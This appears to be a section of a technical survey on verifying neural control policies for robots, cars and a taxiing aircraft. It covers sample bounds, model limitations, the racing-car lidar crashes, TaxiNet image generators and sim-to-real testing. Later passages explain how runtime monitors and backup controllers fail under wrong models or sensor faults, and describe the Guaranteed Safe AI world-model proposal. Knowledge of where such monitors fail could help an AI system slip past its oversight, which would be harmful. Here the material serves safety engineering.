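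The count of 300 is too low here, because the program has adjusted the certificate to fit these very samples. Samari and colleagues give a simple sufficient number,

N ≥ (2/q) (ln(1/δ) + v + 1),

where q is the share of states at which the conditions may fail and δ is the probability that an unlucky sample makes this claim false. A quadratic function of four variables has 10 coefficients. With q = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula asks for 2,800 samples. A more exact version of the rule needs about 1,700.

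Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 5% to one in ten billion increases the number of samples needed only from 2,800 to about 6,800. But halving q doubles the number, and q = 0 would take infinitely many samples. Guarantees of this form are often called PAC guarantees, for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to q. Conformal prediction, which the previous section used to bound a model's errors, gives related guarantees.

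The formula assumes that the fitting problem is convex, which is usually true for polynomials but not for neural networks. For a neural certificate, engineers can instead freeze the trained network and test it on 300 new random states. If its conditions hold at all 300, then with 95% confidence they fail at fewer than 1% of all states. This simple count is valid because nobody used the new states to choose the network.

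Neither result proves safety or stability, even for 99% of runs, because q is a share of states and one run passes through many states. Consider a closed loop that follows x′ = 0.7x, except within 0.005 of the goal x = 0, where it follows x′ = 1.1x. V = x² falls at 99.5% of the states between −1 and 1. A test with 300 random states has a 22% chance of finding no violation, and the resulting claim, that V fails to fall at fewer than 1% of states, is true. Yet only a run that starts at exactly 0 converges, because every other run eventually enters the small interval around the goal, where the state moves away from it.

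In this example the runs stay within 0.0055 of the goal, which may be harmless. A few violations can matter much more for a barrier certificate, because every run that becomes unsafe must cross the certificate's boundary, and the states from which one step can cross it may be a tiny share of all states. Engineers who want a bound on unsafe runs can sample whole runs instead, but the result covers only runs of the length they tested.

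## How far does the need for a model limit verification of real systems?

Researchers disagree about how often engineers can supply the model that a proof of correctness or stability needs, partly because they disagree about what counts as having one. Equations of motion exist for most machines, but a proof about a real machine also depends on how far the machine departs from those equations, on its sensor readings and on what the people around it do.

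### Two views of how often a model exists

Bastani and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that the dynamics are available, which they say is true for most real-world robots, including sophisticated ones such as the walking robot ATLAS. They also defend giving the policy a few physical quantities instead of raw images, arguing that most verification tasks need a model expressed in such quantities anyway.

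Safe RL Team calls exact piecewise linear dynamics a very strong assumption. Samari and colleagues object more broadly that accurate models are often unavailable in practice, and that existing models are typically either incomplete because they are simplified or too complex to be useful.

These statements are compatible. An engineer can derive equations for ATLAS's body from the masses, lengths and joints of its parts, so in that sense the dynamics are available. But the equations have dozens of variables, are far from piecewise linear and don't determine how well a foot grips a wet floor. Even for the cart-pole, whose equations fit in three lines, Bastani and colleagues proved their results only for approximations of those equations.

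### Contact, people and wear

Friction can turn a small parameter error into a completely different motion. A 1-kilogram block on a level floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 doesn't move under a push of 4.7 newtons, because friction can resist up to 0.5 × 9.8 = 4.9 newtons. If the real coefficient is 0.45, the limit is 4.4 newtons and the block slides.

Contact also multiplies the number of cases. Each point where a robot can touch the floor may be in the air, gripping or sliding. A robot with two four-cornered feet therefore has 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations at every step, each with its own equations. Toy Pong also involves contact, but its simple bounces add only a few cases.

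A physics simulator can calculate such contacts, but a verifier usually cannot use it as a model. The simulator computes one next state from one current state, often with a numerical solver whose steps and branches depend on that state. A verifier has to bound the next state for a whole region at once. It can bound a sine with chords and tangents, but thousands of lines of solver code have no comparably simple bound. Simulators also take shortcuts, such as letting objects sink slightly into each other, so a proof about the code would also depend on those shortcuts. Engineers who want a proof therefore have to write a second, simpler model and bound its error.

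People are harder to model than floors. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 1.25 seconds to stop, during which a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s can cover 2.5 metres. If the model allows pedestrians to move in any direction at that speed, the car can't be proved safe at 10 m/s when someone is standing within 2.5 metres of its path a short distance ahead. A car that had to be provably safe under this model would hardly move on many streets. If the model assumes that people stay on the pavement, the proof is easier but doesn't cover anyone who steps off it. Manganaris and colleagues mention a compromise, used by a real robot to navigate around people, that predicts probabilities instead of a worst case. Its guarantee depends on those probabilities being right.

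People also react to the policy. Drivers may start pulling out in front of a car that always yields, so recordings made around one policy may not show how people will behave around a different one.

Finally, machines change after the proof as brakes wear, batteries weaken and loads vary. The proof can cover a range of parameters that includes the expected wear, but if the machine drifts outside that range, the proof no longer applies and provides no way to detect this.

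All of these are problems with the model. The number of state variables and the size of the policy also limit verification, because they increase the computation required even when the model is perfect. Proving stability already takes a lot of computation for a quadrotor with six state variables, so current tools couldn't do it for ATLAS, which has dozens, even with exact equations.

### A verified racing car in a real hallway

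*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) verified neural controllers for a small racing car and then tested them on the real car. The car drives through hallways with right-angle turns at up to about 2.4 metres per second. Each controller chooses the steering angle using only lidar measurements of the distance to the walls in different directions.

The model has two parts. One is a set of equations for the car's position, speed and heading, with parameters fitted to the real car. The other calculates the length of each lidar ray from the car's position and heading and the positions of the walls. A car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, which is long enough to take one corner.

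The lidar made the proof slow to compute. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the verifier, Verisig, could handle only about 40. Near a corner, a small uncertainty about the car's position can make it unclear which wall a ray hits, and the verifier has to analyze every possibility. Analyzing the neural network took only about 10% of the verification time. For a policy with 41 rays, the team divided the starting range into 100 strips of 0.2 centimetres. The strips took more than three hours each on average, and two were still unfinished after 24 hours.

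The team then tested twelve controllers with 21 rays each in a real hallway of the same dimensions. Each controller made ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallway. The table groups the results by verification outcome.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Five verified in strips of 0.5 cm | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
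| Two verified only in strips of 0.2 cm | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One of the verified controllers crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway. When a shiny surface deflects a lidar ray, the sensor registers open space where there is a wall. The model didn't include these reflections. Ivanov and colleagues attribute even the crashes in the covered hallway to lidar faults that they couldn't eliminate.

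The paper reports a strong correlation between verification and safe driving when the surfaces were covered. Its figures don't show this, because 90% of the unverified controllers' runs there were safe, compared with 91% for the verified ones. In the unmodified hallway, the difficulty of the proof was more informative about safety than whether the proof succeeded. A possible explanation is that a policy that reacts sharply to small changes in its input forces the verifier to use narrower strips, and may also react sharply to a missing ray. However, the two groups of verified controllers were trained with different algorithms, which could also explain the difference.

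The team reproduced the problem in simulation by deleting five rays near the corner. The controller that had crashed ten times was then safe in 24% of simulated runs, while two of the more reliable ones were safe in 75% and 83%. So engineers can add the fault to the model once they know about it, but the team could not train a controller that withstood it. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) later treated the same reflections as adversarial noise.

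### Replacing a camera with an image generator

A formula can describe what lidar measures in an empty hallway, but no formula gives the image that a camera will record from a given position. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network that produces images.

They studied TaxiNet, a network that looks at the runway through a camera on the wing of a taxiing Cessna. It estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and a fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The proof had four steps:

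1. Collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, at random positions and headings along 200 metres of runway.
2. Train a generator that turns p, θ and two extra numbers into an image. The extra numbers represent whatever else varies, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.
3. Connect the generator to TaxiNet. The combined network has four inputs, whereas TaxiNet alone has 128, one for each pixel.
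4. Divide the possible states into 16,384 cells, bound the steering angle in each, and follow the cells through the aircraft's equations of motion.

When the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10°, the set of possible states shrinks within 16 seconds to a region near the centreline and stays there. For some starting positions near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, the proof can't rule out that it leaves the runway.

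The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the closest generated one. They also found that extreme values of the two extra numbers often produced unrealistic images. They therefore restricted the range of those numbers, which made the proof cover fewer images. Even when a generated image closely matches a real one, TaxiNet might respond differently to the two. A proof of local robustness around the generated images could rule this out for small differences, and Katz and colleagues suggest combining the two proofs in future work. They also leave other weather and times of day to later research.

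Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, list the simplifications behind the proof. One was shrinking colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 × 16, which made the task easier. The requirement in the proof was also mild. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times, whereas the runway in the proof is 20 metres wide.

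### Describing perception by its errors

A model can also leave out the images and describe only how often the network's estimates are wrong. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) sorts the aircraft's distance from the centreline into five classes and counts TaxiNet's estimates on 11,108 images. The network classified 62% of them correctly, but only 101 of the 398 images in the rarest class. The paper uses these frequencies as the probabilities of each estimate in a model of the closed loop. This model treats errors as independent from one image to the next, but a skid mark or a worn line may cause the same error in many consecutive images.

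The frequencies also depend on the light. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) compares TaxiNet's outputs in bright and dark conditions. For one combination of position and heading, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and confused 44 with a particular neighbouring heading. In the dark, it classified 499 images correctly and made that same error on 621. A proof based on the bright images would therefore use the wrong model in the dark, even though the aircraft, runway and network are the same.

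A change to the camera can matter in the same way. *SAVER* (2024) adds random noise to every pixel and simulates an aircraft that starts 5 metres from the centreline. A statistical test with 381 simulated runs showed that the probability of the aircraft coming within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres is below 90%. This result doesn't contradict the proof by Katz and colleagues, because their generator was not trained to produce such noise.

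### The cost of a better camera model

The extra inputs to the TaxiNet generator have no direct physical meaning, so it is hard to tell which conditions a proof covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) instead train generators whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as lighting, so a range of inputs corresponds to a range of conditions.

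Their main test is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. Its state has only two variables, the distance to the obstacle (0 to 60 metres) and the speed (0 to 30 metres per second). They divide this state space into 10,000 cells. The images are 32 × 32 pixels and come from a driving simulator. The table compares their results with those of Cai, Fan and Bak, who used the older type of generator.

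| Images and method | GPU-hours | Cells proved safe | Cells shown unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, older generator, Cai, Fan and Bak | 374 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey, older generator, Akinwande and colleagues | 1,043 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, new generator, Akinwande and colleagues | 550 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe under any policy. At full braking the car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so no policy could stop it in time from about 32% of the starting states.

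Nearly all of the unresolved colour cells were ones that Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analyzed, and they estimate that analyzing the rest would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. That is a lot of computation for a system with two state variables and very simple equations of motion. The proof is conservative in that it allows the conditions to change arbitrarily every 0.05 seconds. But they trained and tested the generator on simulated images, and they note that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

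### From a simulator to hardware

A statistical test can use the simulator directly, without needing equations, but its result then applies to the simulator. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, August 2026) examines how well such results carry over to the real system.

One method starts with a small region of states that a Lyapunov function certifies for a linear model. It trains a neural policy in simulation and tests it on random scenarios from this region. If the policy breaks a safety limit or earns too little reward in a scenario, the method adds that scenario to the training set and trains the policy again. Once the test shows with 99% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios, the method enlarges the region and repeats the process.

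The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. If both figures are ratios of volumes, the two regions grew by about the same amount along each axis, an average of about 57%. Four policies from standard reinforcement learning methods all failed the same test, and on the cart-pole's initial region they broke the safety limits in 2.5% to 14% of scenarios.

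The team then tried the verified policies on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor, with and without a powerful fan blowing at them. Two versions of the cart-pole policy, one trained with noise in its observations and actions and one trained without it, had passed the simulated test without a violation. On the real cart-pole, the version trained with noise settled within 58 to 86 steps, or less than 2 seconds, in all six test conditions. The other took at least 699 steps, or 14 seconds, a difference the simulated test had not revealed.

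Some policies that had passed an earlier round of verification failed outright. On the cart-pole, the policy trained without noise and verified only for the initial region couldn't stabilize the pole. For the quadrotor, neither first-round policy completed its course when moved to a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for a policy to work on hardware. Their tests support this for two machines, but a few runs per machine can't establish a failure rate as low as 1%. They leave a tighter link between statistical verification and real-world guarantees to future work.

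### How engineers check large robot policies

Manganaris and colleagues write that the most capable robot policies increasingly use transformers, the type of network behind language models, or diffusion models, which produce actions by gradually removing noise. Most verifiers can't analyze such policies, although some early work has begun to.

For the braking car, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's perception network, which uses the attention mechanism found in transformers, with a simpler convolutional one. In about 10 GPU-hours, they could verify 120 cells with the simpler network, 55 with an attention network of similar size and only 10 with the original. The original estimates distances more than twice as accurately, so engineers would prefer to install it even though it is the hardest to verify.

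For large policies, researchers therefore rely on weaker checks, such as falsification and monitors that run while the robot works. Some monitors check for unfamiliar states, known kinds of failure or violations of a written rule. Others use a vision-language model to judge whether something has gone wrong. Manganaris and colleagues report that such monitors have worked on real robots with one and two arms. These monitors can stop a robot that is about to fail, but they don't prove that it will always be stopped in time.

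### Measuring the gap between model and machine

Before relying on a model, engineers can use conformance testing to check it against the real machine. They start both in the same state, apply the same actions and compare what happens. If the machine does something that the model doesn't allow, they widen the model to include that behavior and repeat the proof.

Suppose the model is x′ = 1.2x + u + w, where |w| is at most 0.03, and the policy is u = −0.5x. The proof from an earlier section then guarantees that every run converges to the band |x| ≤ 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.1. In a test from x = 1 with u = −0.5, the model predicts a next state between 0.67 and 0.73. If the machine moves to 0.76, the limit on w has to rise to at least 0.06, and the guaranteed band widens to |x| ≤ 0.2. (This assumes that the measurement is exact. A sensor error of 0.03 could also explain the result.)

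The racing car's test runs were good evidence that the model was too narrow, even though the proofs were sound. In the model, a car driven by a verified controller never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall, so each crash meant that the car had reached a state the model ruled out. Verified controllers crashed in 6 of 70 runs with the surfaces covered and in 23 of 70 with them uncovered.

Measuring how close the generated runway images come to the training images is a similar test for a camera model. But it compares the generator with the flight simulator, so it can't show how close either is to a real camera. Measurements also can't show that a model is wide enough, only that it is too narrow.

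### Monitors with a backup controller

Another approach leaves the learned policy unverified and adds a simple backup controller that can bring the system to safety. A monitor checks each action before the system carries it out, and allows it only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

A car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s, with a backup controller that brakes at 8 m/s², needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.05 seconds, the car can travel another metre before the next check, so the backup must take over at least 26 metres from the obstacle. As long as these figures are right, the car stops in time whatever the learned policy does, so the proof doesn't need to analyse the policy, which can be a transformer of any size.

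The figures come from a model, though. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor is still set for 8 m/s², the backup takes over too late and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 metres per second. The monitor has to be set for 4 m/s² to be safe on wet roads, but it then interrupts the policy much earlier than necessary on dry ones.

This model is still much smaller than the one needed for a proof about the learned policy, because it only has to describe one manoeuvre. But not every machine has such a manoeuvre. A car can stop, but a walking robot that freezes mid-step may fall, and an aircraft has to keep flying. For machines like the robot and the aircraft, finding the states from which the backup can still recover is itself a reachability problem that depends on the dynamics.

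The monitor also needs correct information about the current state. If it used the same lidar as the racing car's policy, a reflection could keep both from detecting the wall, and the monitor would not intervene. A check on the sensor readings can help, but may miss the hardest cases. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* applies such a check to TaxiNet, and the check rejects 1,983 of the 11,108 images. In the rarest position class, the share of correct answers rises only from 25% to 30%.

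### Verifying advanced AI against a world model

Some AI researchers want to extend model-based proof to much more general systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, the specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British funding body, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the idea.

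Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world, and that sufficiently accurate models of the most worrying threats are out of reach. The proposal already allows for the first point, since its guarantees are explicitly relative to the world model. The remaining disagreement is whether a model can be broad enough to include what really happens and still narrow enough for a useful proof. For the racing car, a model that allowed for missing lidar rays would have been closer to reality, but the team learned from the crashes which rays go missing, and then couldn't train a controller that withstood the fault. A world model for a general AI system would have to include many more such faults before they occur, as well as the ways people respond to the system.
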